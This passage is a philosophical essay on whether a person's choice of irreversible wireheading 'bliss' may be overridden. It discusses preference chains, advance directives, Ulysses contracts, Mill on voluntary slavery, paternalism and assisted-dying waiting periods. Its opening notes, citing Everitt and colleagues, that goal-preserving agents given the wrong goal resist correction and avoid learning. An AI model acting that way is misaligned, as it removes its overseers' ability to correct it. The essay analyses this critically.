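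The theorem also doesn't show that people ought to be realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that these agents perform well by the standard of their initial goals, and point out that this can be a drawback. If the designers gave an agent the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns what is valuable, it will have an incentive to stop learning. A 15-year-old girl who judged everything by her current goals would have reason to avoid any book or friend that might give her better ones.

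### A chain of small changes

People could also reach permanent bliss gradually. Tom hates the idea of permanent bliss, but he might like to spend a tenth of his waking time in a milder version that he can leave. Suppose each additional tenth changes his tastes slightly, so that he would then like one tenth more. Call ordinary life stage 0 and permanent bliss stage 10. At stage *n*, Tom rates a life at stage *m* by how far it is from the stage he would like best:

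*u*ₙ(*m*) = −|*m* − (*n* + 1)|

| Tom's present stage | Staying there | Moving up one stage and stopping | Ending at stage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At every stage, Tom prefers the next one to staying where he is. If he looks only one step ahead, he takes all ten steps and ends in permanent bliss, which he would have rated lowest at stage 0.

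So approval doesn't carry over from step to step. Tom judges each step by different tastes, so no single Tom prefers every stage to the one before it. If Tom at stage 0 did, consistency would require him to prefer stage 10 to stage 0. Approval does carry over for the realistic agent, because every version of it must meet the first goal's standard. Everitt and colleagues prove that a version which acts well by that goal will never hand over to one that doesn't, so the last version acts as well by the goal as the first.

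Tom might take into account how he will choose later, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*. At stage 0, he would then expect to end at stage 10 if he started, so he would compare −9 with −1 and decline, even though he would like the first tenth. He would accept the first tenth if it did not change his tastes.

He could also plan to take the first tenth and then stop, and keep to the plan whatever he wants later. This is *resolute choice*, and it would get him exactly what he wants now. Pettigrew objects that if people had to keep to plans for their whole lives, they could never act on a new preference, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

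His objection also applies to giving the first self a veto over where the chain ends. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" some people make from the political left to the right as they age. A radical of 20 might be horrified to learn how she will vote at 70, even though she might approve of each small change of mind as it happens. Few people would conclude that her vote at 70 isn't really hers.

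A better conclusion is that Tom's agreement to one step covers only that step. A clinic can't count his yes at stage 0 as consent to permanent bliss, and if it knows that nearly everyone who starts goes on to permanent bliss, it should tell him. At stage 9 he says yes to permanent bliss. If he understands the offer and can still decide competently, a person who respects choice has the same reason to accept his answer as to accept Ada's. It would be strange to reject it because an earlier Tom, who no longer exists, would have disagreed, unless someone had arranged the small steps to get around his refusal.

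### Directives written before dementia

Doctors already face conflicts between an earlier self and a later one. For example, some people who write advance directives later seem happy in the condition they dreaded. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends the authority of the earlier choice, which he calls precedent autonomy.

Dworkin argues that we should respect people's choices because autonomy lets them shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do. That explanation would also give a directive little force, because people who write one have never experienced dementia. On Dworkin's view, what happens to someone in dementia is part of a life that she was entitled to shape.

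Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day. If an accident has deranged him and he would be appalled on recovering, they should not. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin's answer depends on whether he could still run his own life when he changed his mind.

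In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin applied the idea to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. He thought that if she had asked, while competent, not to be kept alive in this condition, that wish should prevail. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the deaths of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

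Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's may still value her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska holds that having values is enough to give the patient's present interests authority, and that other people should help her act on those values.

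Suppose that before the staff put Tom into bliss, he had signed a directive asking to be woken if this ever happened, and that he can still be woken. Dworkin's argument favors waking him. Dresser's concern for what patients can still enjoy is a reason to leave him, though waking Tom wouldn't kill him. On Jaworska's view, the answer depends on whether he still values anything or only feels pleasure. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, think earlier wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed someone's psychology and nothing can restore their autonomy. Waking Tom would restore his autonomy, so their reason for setting a directive aside wouldn't apply to him.

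Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if a person with severe dementia were no longer the same person as before. Parfit's view of later selves therefore threatens advance directives as well. Ada's request is less vulnerable to this objection, because she isn't asking anyone to act against her later self's wishes, and her two selves would disagree only if something went wrong.

The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) describes a ruling on such a conflict. A nursing home doctor had ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia on the basis of an earlier written statement. According to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020), the woman was 74 and had written that she wanted to die when she felt the time had come. By the time the doctor acted, she could no longer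 form or express such a wish.

The court upheld the finding that the doctor had acted with due care. It ruled that a doctor may follow an earlier written request in which the patient specifically asked to die if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what she meant. The court also set aside the decision of a disciplinary committee, which had given the doctor a warning because it saw no room for interpretation.

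The ruling still gives considerable weight to the present patient. It still requires unbearable suffering, so a doctor couldn't follow Margo's directive while she was happy. A patient's behavior can also prevent euthanasia if it shows that her condition isn't the one she described. This rule about behavior would suit Ada's case. Suppose she told the clinic to ignore anything she did once she was in bliss, and then spent her days weeping. The staff wouldn't need to decide whether the earlier or the later Ada had authority, because she wouldn't be in the bliss she had asked for.

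### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's story, Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while they sail past the Sirens. A *Ulysses contract* is an agreement in which a person asks others to disregard what she says later. Psychiatric patients sometimes want one so that they can get treatment during a relapse even if they refuse it.

Such agreements don't always hold. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., a psychiatric patient who agreed to try an experimental drug. He first had to stop taking his usual medication. Without it, he became psychotic and refused the new drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override his refusal.

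These contracts are harder to defend when the person who wants to withdraw is competent. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends them even then, for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. One of its arguments is that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than when she signed. That argument doesn't apply if she is as competent as before and has changed her mind. Dworkin sides with the later decision in that case. Jennifer Radden discussed the problem in *Second Thoughts* (1994). According to the philosopher Zak Kopeikin, she regards both binding oneself and changing one's mind as expressions of autonomy.

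Suppose Ada signs up for wireheading on Monday and tells the clinic to ignore any doubts she has on Friday. On Friday she is frightened but lucid, and says no. The clinic should stop, because if her fear was only nerves, she can ask again the following week. If the clinic goes ahead and she had really changed her mind, she can never act on that change.

Tom might instead sign a contract at 40 that forbids every clinic to give him bliss, even if he later begs for it. At 50 he asks for it, competently and without pressure. Pettigrew calls this kind of conflict the *binding problem*. If autonomy belongs to each self, the contract takes away an option that Tom wants at 50, but if it belongs to the whole person, Tom may be governing his life by keeping to the contract. Even then, it isn't obvious why Tom at 40 should speak for Tom at 50, since both are part of the whole person.

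Parfit gives an example in which the earlier self claims this authority. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. The document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he no longer exists. But her husband is lucid and the land is his, so keeping the promise means overruling him.

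Ulysses contracts are easiest to accept when the change is temporary. In Pettigrew's example, someone at 1:00 wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on he wants to stay for thirty, but by 1:31 he wishes he had stopped after five. An app that logs him off after five minutes does what he wants both beforehand and afterwards. The same is true of psychiatric patients who are grateful after a relapse that their contracts were enforced. But nobody comes out of permanent bliss to judge whether Tom's contract was wise. Tom in bliss will be glad if the clinic ignores it, though Tom at 60 may be glad if the clinic enforces it.

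## Whether a choice may be overridden to keep later choices open

A clinic that turns Tom away at 50 because of the contract he signed at 40 is at least carrying out a wish he once had. Ada has signed no such contract. Anyone who keeps her from bliss to protect her later choices overrides the only decision she has made about it, so they cannot appeal to an earlier wish and need some other justification.

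Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem by imagining a person who wants to sell himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill raises the case in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. He also accepts that a contract to become a slave should be void, even though the seller seems to harm only himself.

### Mill's slavery argument

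The passage is short, but Archard (1990), in *Freedom Not to be Free*, devoted thirteen pages to it. Mill's argument goes roughly like this.

1. If a person's voluntary acts don't harm others, people should leave them alone out of consideration for his liberty.
2. His choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable, and letting him pursue his good in his own way usually serves it best.
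3. By selling himself as a slave, he gives up every later use of his liberty.
4. He therefore defeats the purpose for which others let him dispose of his own life.
5. His remaining a slave doesn't show that he finds slavery endurable, because he can't leave.
6. So the principle of liberty doesn't require that he be free to give up his freedom, and the law may treat the contract as void.

Mill adds that his reasons extend far beyond slavery, so it is fair to apply them to Ada's case. Three readings of those reasons have different implications for her.

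On one reading, it is self-contradictory to use freedom to end freedom. Mill encourages this by writing that it is "not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom". But people can spend their last coin, and a parliament can vote to dissolve itself. Ada would contradict herself only if she chose bliss in order to go on choosing, and she is choosing it for the pleasure. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), accuses Mill of fudging the meaning of "freedom" in that sentence. (This is a different Dworkin from the one who wrote about Margo.)

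Dworkin prefers to read Mill as saying that selling oneself into slavery leaves a person with less freedom in total, because he loses all his future choices. The sale does reduce his total freedom, but Mill can't have thought that was enough to make a contract void. C. L. Ten's *Paternalism* (1980), a chapter of a book on Mill, points out that people often accept a net loss of freedom in return for income or comfort, and that Mill never suggested stopping them. He even opposed interfering with Mormon polygamy because the wives had married voluntarily, though he thought the practice violated the principle of liberty. Ten concludes that slavery must be special because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

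The last reading is that the sale removes the reason for deferring to the person. Each day a servant stays when he could leave is new evidence that the job suits him, but a slave's staying isn't evidence because he can't leave. Dworkin replies that the question is whether to allow the sale, which the man chooses freely. The man may be right that slavery is his best option, and the lack of later evidence doesn't make his original choice less informative.

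Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) has a version of the argument that avoids this reply. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Mill says that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them at some distant time. The presumption in favor of a person's judgment holds only if he judges from experience and can reverse the decision if experience shows it was wrong. Ada meets neither condition, since she has never been in permanent bliss and could not leave it, so this part of Mill's case fits her best. But Mill was worried about people who find out too late that they were wrong. Ada's experience will never show her that she was wrong, because she will be enjoying herself and will no longer apply the standards by which her choice might be a mistake.

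Ten suggests another defense on Mill's behalf. Suppose a man sells himself into slavery, comes to detest it after a few years, and refuses to obey. If the owner goes to court and the law forces the man back to work, the law is helping one person harm another against his present wishes. Refusing to recognize the contract therefore protects the man from someone else, rather than interfering with him for his own good. Ten would still let a man live as another's slave for life if he never changed his mind, and would enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often enough.

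This seems the best defense of Mill's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on a paradox about freedom or on the idea that more freedom is always better. But it doesn't apply to Ada, because she will never try to leave and so nobody will ask a court to send her back.

### Nozick's opposite view

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick wrote that he believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, notes that neither Nozick nor Judith Jarvis Thomson, who later took the same view, gave an argument for it. Hillel Steiner did argue for it, holding that a person's ownership of himself is a right he can waive like any other, and that waiving it might be the best way to get what he wants.

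The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) denies that people could sell themselves into slavery under Nozick's theory, because he treats rights as inviolable limits on what others may do. The book is discussing a different passage, an allegory in which people sell shares in themselves and the buyers come to resemble a state. But Nozick's remark that people could sell themselves into slavery is clear enough, and it is consistent with his view of rights, just as Ada may give away her house even though nobody may take it without her consent.

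Frederick thinks some people might find their greatest fulfilment in serving another person completely. He describes one type of person who could make good decisions but finds deciding so stressful that they would rather someone else did it, even if less well. He thinks everyone has to discover by trial and error what sort of life suits them, and that they may try being a slave. Because they may be mistaken, however, he would allow only fixed-term contracts, which the law would enforce.

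If Ada mainly wants a rest from making decisions, she resembles this man. Frederick's reason for limiting the term also applies to her, because a person in permanent bliss can no longer discover that another life would have suited her better. But the same reason would apply to anyone who settles a question for good. Someone who has found the life she wants may reasonably stop looking, even though she can't be certain of it.

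### How bliss differs from slavery

Ada's request differs from a slavery contract in several ways.

- No master gains power over her. In the contract Frederick describes, the slave must obey all the owner's lawful commands and can't release himself, and the owner may use any amount of force, including killing him. Ada's clinic gives her no orders. It does control the machines that keep her alive, which is a kind of power, but she has agreed only to let it look after her.
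- She doesn't suffer, and she doesn't come to regret her choice.
- She keeps what she bargained for. Frederick points out that a slave has to spend his price or give it away before his slavery begins, since the owner could otherwise order him to hand it back. Ada's reward is the bliss itself.
- A slave can still think about his situation and form plans, and his owner may free him. Ada loses the ability to decide and will never regain it.

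Ada's bliss is harder to defend than slavery only because she loses her ability to decide. People who condemn slavery because it is cruel, or because one person rules another, have little reason to object to her procedure. But if slavery is wrong because it takes away choice, Ada's bliss is worse than slavery.

Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, argues that voluntary slavery is unjust. A slave and his owner have the same capacity to reflect on their lives and plan them, so it is unjust for only the owner to have the right to do so. This is true even if the slave sold himself, because his right to run his life depends on his mental capacities, and signing a contract doesn't change them. Sneddon distinguishes *shallow autonomy*, which is acting on a desire one wants to have, from *deep autonomy*, which is working out which desires and values are worth having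 and living accordingly. He thinks the law may restrict shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy.

Sneddon's argument doesn't give a reason to refuse Ada. If the procedure destroys her capacity to plan a life, she also loses the right that depends on it, so nobody denies her a right she still has. If a gentler procedure left her so content that she never used the capacity, she would keep the capacity and the right. The argument is doubtful even for slavery, because people can give up rights without any change to their minds, as they do when they sell a car or join the army. The signing is itself a new fact that can make a moral difference.

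### Soft and hard paternalism

Stopping Ada for her own good would be *paternalism*, which Dworkin defines roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only their welfare, happiness, interests or values. Soft paternalism permits interference only when the choice is not informed, competent and voluntary, while hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is all three.

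Mill accepted something close to soft paternalism. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks others may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him cross if he likes.

Joel Feinberg is the best-known modern defender of soft paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, summarizes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if the state must intervene briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. According to Arneson's later article, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg rejected the doctrine that preventing harm to the actor himself is always a good reason for a criminal law.

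If Ada thought about bliss for years without prompting, a soft paternalist can ask for tests and conversations but must then let her go ahead. If the firm persuaded her, the paternalist can also insist that she talk with someone who gains nothing from her answer, because it is doubtful whether her wish is her own.

A soft paternalist could try to refuse both women by requiring a choice to be more fully voluntary when the stakes are higher. It makes sense to check more carefully before an irreversible procedure. But a standard that no human being could meet would ban bliss for everyone, even if it were called a test of voluntariness. We can check the standard by asking whether it would also disqualify people who turn bliss down. If a refusal doesn't have to be perfectly informed and calm, it is hard to see why an acceptance should.

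Hard paternalists can accept that Ada's choice is valid and still stop her. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues that people often choose irrationally and defeat their own goals, and that the government would often serve those goals better by stopping them. This argument works well for a smoker who wants to live to 90, but it gives no clear reason to stop Ada, whose goal is pleasure, because the procedure would give her an enormous amount of it. A paternalist who wants to stop her needs to claim that she has the wrong goal, or that her choosing matters whatever her goals are.

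### Preserving a wider range of freedom

Dworkin's first proposal takes the second of these routes. He thinks the main reason for forbidding slavery contracts is to preserve people's liberty to make future choices, and he concludes that "paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned. Ada's case seems to fit this principle perfectly, since stopping her takes away one option and preserves forty years of others.

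But because of the word "only", this rules out paternalism for other reasons without establishing that interfering is right whenever it would preserve more freedom. Dworkin works out when it is right by asking what fully rational people would agree to in advance. People know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or frightened, so he thinks it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own mistakes. He thinks they would want insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, especially those that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices afterwards. His examples are taking addictive drugs and decisions that destroy a person's mental or physical capacities.

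Permanent bliss fits this description very well. Yet Dworkin doesn't conclude that people would accept a ban on everything that fits it. He thinks they would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced wait, since a severe depression or a fright may pass. He suggests a board that would have to talk to the person but could not refuse. He also wants the authorities to prove that a restriction prevents real harm, and to use the least restrictive means available, even if it costs more.

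Whether a ban is worth having as insurance depends on how often people choose bliss by mistake. Suppose a share *q* of the people who ask for it are wrong by their own standards and would each lose 40 units of whatever they care about, while the others would each gain 20. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Average result per person who asks | Better than a ban if |
|---|---|---|
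| No restriction | 20(1 − *q*) − 40*q* | *q* is below 1/3 |
| A delay that catches three quarters of the mistakes | 20(1 − *q*) − 10*q* | *q* is below 2/3 |
| Ban | 0 | |

A one-year delay also takes away a fortieth of the bliss, but this reduces the gains and the remaining losses in the same proportion, so the limit stays at two thirds. A ban is the best insurance only if most people who ask are wrong, or if many of them would still be wrong after a long delay.

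This result is much more favorable to Ada than adding up options, which rules out the offer if even 1 person in 300 would accept it. The results differ because the insurance calculation starts from what people want protected. Someone who cares mainly about continuing to choose would count every acceptance as a disaster and choose the ban as insurance. Ada wouldn't choose the ban, and there is no obvious reason why her preference should count for less. Dworkin himself warns that an argument about what rational people would accept may really be an argument about values.

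He also describes the way parents restrict their children as a wager that the children will later see that the parents were right. Stopping Ada can usefully be seen as the same kind of wager. Her gladness after the procedure would be poor evidence, but her opinion at 60, after twenty years of refusals, would be better. The people who stopped her would win the wager if she were relieved by then, but if she still wanted bliss and resented those twenty years, they would lose it, and she would have suffered for their mistake.

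Donald Regan, an American legal philosopher, explored a stronger idea in the 1970s. If freedom is good, the state might try to give each person as much of it as possible over her life, and take a little now if that saves more later. This turns Dworkin's limit on interfering into a reason for it. Such a state would stop Ada, because refusing her would take away far less freedom than the forty years of it that would be saved.

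Ten also describes and rejects an argument of Regan's that depends on later selves. A motorcyclist rides without a helmet, has a serious accident, and comes to regret the risk. Regan thinks he has then become a different person in the relevant respect, so the ride harmed someone else, and Mill's principle would allow the state to prevent it. Ten replies that the same reasoning would make it unfair to punish the rider. The rider has also made promises unrelated to motorcycles, and a punishment that kept him from fulfilling them would fall on an innocent "promise-maker".

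Ten's other objection is more important for Ada. There is no later self to harm if the accident kills the rider, leaves him unconscious, or damages his brain so badly that he can't form new values and reject his old ones. So the argument would let the state prevent a broken leg that the rider would regret, but not an injury so severe that he couldn't regret anything.

Once Ada is in permanent bliss, she will never reject the decision that put her there, so this argument gives no reason to stop her. It might give a reason to forbid a faulty procedure that left her able to wish she had refused. But a law based on this argument would be flawed, because the clinic could comply by making the procedure more thorough and removing whatever part of her mind might have objected.

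### Vows, children and mountains

If the state may stop people whenever this preserves more of their freedom, it may stop many people besides Ada. It could stop people from joining a strict religious order or having children, since adding up options already counted against both choices.

Maximizing freedom would also count against dangerous sports. Suppose a 40-year-old climber with 40 years left plans an expedition that has a 1% chance of killing her. On average, she loses 0.4 years of choosing, or nearly five months. Unless the expedition adds as much freedom to the rest of her life, someone who maximizes her freedom has a reason to keep her at home. If she makes thirty such trips, she has about a 26% chance of dying on one of them. Dworkin recognizes this problem, and says that people are entitled to take some very great risks with their lives and that a ban on climbing could deprive someone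 of an activity central to who she is.

Ten is suspicious of the usual way of separating mountain climbing from less glamorous risks, such as riding without a seat belt. People who admire mountaineers tend to think that only the climbing is worth the danger, but a driver may hate seat belts more than they can imagine and care less about injury than they do. People could easily dismiss bliss in the same way. A person who loves her work finds it hard to believe that anyone could sensibly prefer forty years of pleasure to it, and she may mistake her disbelief for an objective fact about the value of bliss.

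A defender of the wider-range test could answer that it should apply only to total and permanent loss of choice. A nun can usually leave her order, though with some difficulty. Parents go on making decisions, and the climber will probably come home. Ada, however, would be certain to lose all her later choices.

This line isn't arbitrary, because having no chance to leave bliss is different in kind from having a few. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, takes Ten's view of slavery to be that people have a right to make mistakes but can't give up the possibility of correcting them. Suppose a different clinic brings people out of bliss for ten minutes a year and lets them leave if they want to. Over forty years, Ada would have less than seven hours of choosing. But in any of those minutes she could choose to take back the rest of her life, so they would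 be worth far more than their length suggests.

The line is harder to apply when the result is uncertain. Suppose Ada asks instead for a drug with a 99% chance of producing permanent bliss and a 1% chance of doing nothing. Anyone who would stop the procedure would surely stop the drug. They would probably let her climb, although the climb has a 1% chance of ending her choices just as completely. So the line needs a minimum level of risk, and the idea of total loss doesn't provide one.

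Like the climber, who hopes to survive, Ada may not want to lose her later choices. She is aiming at pleasure, and she might be delighted if she could have it and go on making decisions as well. Even if she did want to stop deciding, that wish would not change how much choice she lost. It would matter more to someone who thinks it shows a lack of respect for her own agency, but that is a view about how Ada ought to regard herself, and it would need a separate defense.

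Total and permanent loss also isn't enough by itself to justify stopping someone, or doctors would have to refuse sedation to dying patients. Even a uniquely large loss can be Ada's to accept. It seems more reasonable to treat such a loss as a reason for unusual care about consent, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. How much care is needed depends on how much life is left.

### Suicide and assisted dying

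Death is the most familiar way to end all of one's choices, so anyone who would stop Ada to protect Ada's later choices has to say what they think about suicide and assisted dying.

According to Sneddon, Richard Doerflinger argued in 1989 that people who support assisted suicide in the name of freedom defeat their own purpose, because death ends freedom. He thought society sometimes has to limit a particular choice to protect freedom itself, as it does when it stops people from selling themselves into slavery. An opponent might answer that a slave is worse off than a dead person, because the slave goes on living with very little freedom, whereas the dead person doesn't exist. Doerflinger replied that someone who values freedom can't consistently rank a little of it below none.

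If Doerflinger's argument is right, it also applies to bliss, because Ada in bliss has exactly as much choice as she would have if she were dead. Someone who accepts the argument can consistently forbid people to choose either bliss or death. A serious drawback is that the argument makes no exception for people in agony, since their deaths end their choices too.

Sneddon disagrees with Doerflinger, arguing that a slave keeps the capacity to run his life and loses only the right to do so, while death removes the capacity as well. He also says that a right to shape one's life isn't a duty to go on living it. A person may decide after deep reflection that her life should end, and that decision can be part of how she shapes it. Ada could say the same about deciding to spend the second half of her life in bliss.

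Most people who would stop Ada but allow assisted dying will say that the difference is suffering. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it concerns how well a person's life is going. People who give it also accept that relief from pain can be worth more than all the choices the patient would still have made. To justify stopping Ada, they must then hold that her later choices are worth more than forty years of intense pleasure, though not more than escaping severe pain. Many people believe that preventing suffering matters more than adding pleasure, and they may be right. Their objection to bliss then depends on a view about the value of pleasure as well as the value of choice.

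Other cases don't involve suffering. An otherwise healthy 40-year-old Jehovah's Witness who has lost blood in an accident might refuse a transfusion that would give her forty more years. Dworkin points out that rejecting a substance she regards as impure may matter more to her than living. If doctors should respect her refusal, they should sometimes let a person lose all her later choices for a reason others think is mistaken.

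The Witness only wants the doctors not to give her blood, while Ada wants them to operate, and respecting a refusal requires less of other people than granting a request. This explains why the doctors may turn Ada down but must not give the Witness blood. It doesn't explain why anyone may stop a willing surgeon from operating on Ada, because once she has a surgeon, she is only asking others not to interfere, as the Witness is.

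Bliss also differs from death because it leaves a person who can be neglected or exploited. Ada will depend on the clinic for forty years and won't be able to complain. Pérez Salazar recounts that Mill, thinking of husbands and fathers, wrote in the *Principles* that so-called protectors had become the only people against whom anyone ordinarily needed protection. The risk to Ada is real, but the way to address it is to inspect the clinic. It would justify a ban only if nobody could make the clinic trustworthy.

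### Five ways to stand in her way

"Overriding Ada's choice" can mean refusing to supply the procedure, refusing to enforce agreements about it, delaying it, banning it, or taking her out once she is in. A reason strong enough to justify one of these may be much too weak to justify another.

Refusing to supply bliss needs the least justification. A surgeon may decline because she finds the procedure distasteful or would rather treat the sick, and a public health service may decline because the money would do more good elsewhere. Neither has to claim that Ada is making a mistake. But if the state controls all the clinics or refuses to license any of them, its refusal amounts to a ban.

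Mill's remedy for slavery agreements was to refuse to enforce them. In the *Principles*, he says that courts refuse to enforce some promises in the interest of the person who made them, or because of the general policy of the state. This works against slavery because the owner needs the courts, or at least the right to use force, to stop the slave from walking away.

With bliss, the effect is nearly the opposite. The clinic needs no court to keep Ada where she is, but its promise to feed her, maintain the equipment and keep the pleasure going for forty years does need enforcing. If courts treated the whole contract as void, the clinic could still take her savings, put her into bliss and then stop looking after her. Courts should therefore enforce the clinic's duties to her, even if they disapprove of the arrangement. They could still refuse to enforce any promise Ada made to undergo the procedure,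 so that she could back out at any time before it began.

Voiding a contract may also fail to stop people from making it. In a letter to the American economist Henry George, which Pérez Salazar quotes, Mill discussed Chinese laborers who came to the United States under contracts that bound them to particular employers. He regarded these contracts as a form of slavery, even though they were usually for a fixed term. He also knew that people made them although they had no legal force, and he therefore wanted to make it a crime to enter into them. So Mill was sometimes willing to do more than refuse to enforce an agreement, at least where employers had so much power over the people they hired.

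Delay is easiest to justify if it gives someone a chance to learn something. Feinberg's temporary intervention and Dworkin's wait before suicide both give that chance, and a soft paternalist can accept them even for Ada. Waiting a year would deprive her of one fortieth of the bliss she is asking for, which seems a small loss for a better chance of catching a mistake. Mill objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because this would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a warning label, because no buyer could wish not to know that the stuff was poisonous. But people who buy poison usually want to kill rats, and most of them can still make other choices afterwards, so a stricter check is reasonable for a procedure that nobody can reverse.

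A delay also needs an end. If the clinic asks Ada to wait a year, then keeps finding reasons to add another until she is 80, it has refused her without having to defend the refusal. Once the clinic has learned what it can about her competence and wishes, making her wait longer needs the same justification as a ban.

A ban on the procedure would be what Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism. It restricts the clinic, which wants to operate, to protect Ada, who wants the operation. He suggests that this may need stronger reasons than restricting the person being protected, since the clinic loses some liberty and gets no benefit. If Ada's choice is valid, a ban for her own good is also hard paternalism, and anyone defending it has to explain why her later choices count for more than the one she is making.

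Concern for other people gives better reasons for a ban. Pérez Salazar reports one from Arneson, who argues that Mill's principle may be unfair even if Mill's case for it succeeds. Freedom most benefits people who use it well, and it can harm people who are already worse off. Arneson finds this unacceptable even if the more able gain more than the least able lose. Ada has had years to think and understands what she is asking for. Somebody lonely, badly informed and short of money might sign after one conversation with a persuasive firm. If no test could tell the two apart, and many more people were in the second position than in Ada's, a ban might be fair even though it wronged her. Its defenders should then admit that they are refusing Ada for other people's sake, and not claim to be protecting her freedom.

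Dworkin gives a related reason for banning duels. Without a ban, many people would have to fight to prove their courage when they would rather not. People could face similar pressure to enter bliss if, for instance, families began to expect elderly relatives to go in so as not to be a burden. A ban would then give those relatives an excuse to stay out. This reason for a ban applies only in a society where such pressure exists, and only for as long as it lasts.

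Taking Ada out of bliss once she is there is the hardest of the five to justify. It would override the decision she made at 40, which was about exactly these years and still stands even though she isn't making a choice now. It would also take away something she has, and might cause severe distress, whereas a ban only keeps her from getting it. And waking her at 60 would save at most twenty years of choosing, half of what a ban would have saved.

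The staff would probably not save even that much without further force. Once Ada could choose again, she might immediately ask to go back. The staff would have to refuse her, perhaps every week until she was 80, so removing her once would also commit them to a ban.

The case for waking Ada is much stronger if her consent was never valid. If an investigation found that the clinic had lied to her or that someone had forged her signature, waking her would let her make the decision that somebody else made for her, and she could go back if she wanted. A change in public opinion would not be a comparable reason. If the state banned bliss when Ada was 60, it could close the clinics to new patients and still leave her where she was, because the choice was lawful and hers to make when she entered.

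## Rules that allow bliss but keep a way back

There are several compromises between banning bliss and giving it to Ada for good. A clinic could make her wait, sell her a fixed term she can renew, or bring her out at set intervals. It could also leave her an exit she can use at any time, or let an outsider watch over her or check her consent. Some of these compromises give her less than she asked for. A clinic that regularly wakes her to ask whether she wants more isn't selling her permanent bliss, even if she says yes every time.

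### Waiting before the start

Laws on assisted dying already make people wait before an irreversible decision. Jeanne (2023), an Oregon health official, explained the state's rules to Irish legislators in *Opening statement*. A patient must ask aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and then in writing before two witnesses. She must also be able to take the drug herself. Washington State has cut its wait from 15 days to 7, according to *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards* by the USCCB, the American Catholic bishops' conference, which opposes these laws.

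Canada requires a longer wait when death is not near. The CMPA, which advises Canadian doctors on legal matters, says such a patient must wait at least 90 days from the start of the first assessment. The Department of Justice Canada justified the stricter rules by how serious a mistake would be, since the patient might have grown more comfortable with her condition or found a treatment. By this reasoning, Ada should wait even longer, because she is healthy and has forty years to lose.

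A wait protects Ada from deciding in a passing mood, and it may also weaken the effect of a good sales talk. Fifteen days would probably be too short to weaken that effect much. In their 2026 experiments on British policy proposals, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI systems' persuasive effect had faded five to ten months after the conversations. The offerer would also have to leave Ada alone during the wait, or it would have longer to persuade her.

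Waiting periods tend to shrink. In Oregon, 20% of patients were exempt from the 15-day wait in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to Oregon Right to Life, a group that campaigns against the law and takes its figures from the state's reports. In 2025 the state's lawmakers considered a bill to reduce the wait to 48 hours. Some exceptions are easy to defend, such as Canada's, which allows a 90-day wait to be shortened if the patient is about to lose the capacity to decide, according to the Department of Justice Canada. Ada has no such reason to hurry, since only the procedure threatens her capacity. But her clinic would have a commercial reason to ask for exemptions, and it could describe each extra month of waiting as a month of bliss that the law was taking from her.

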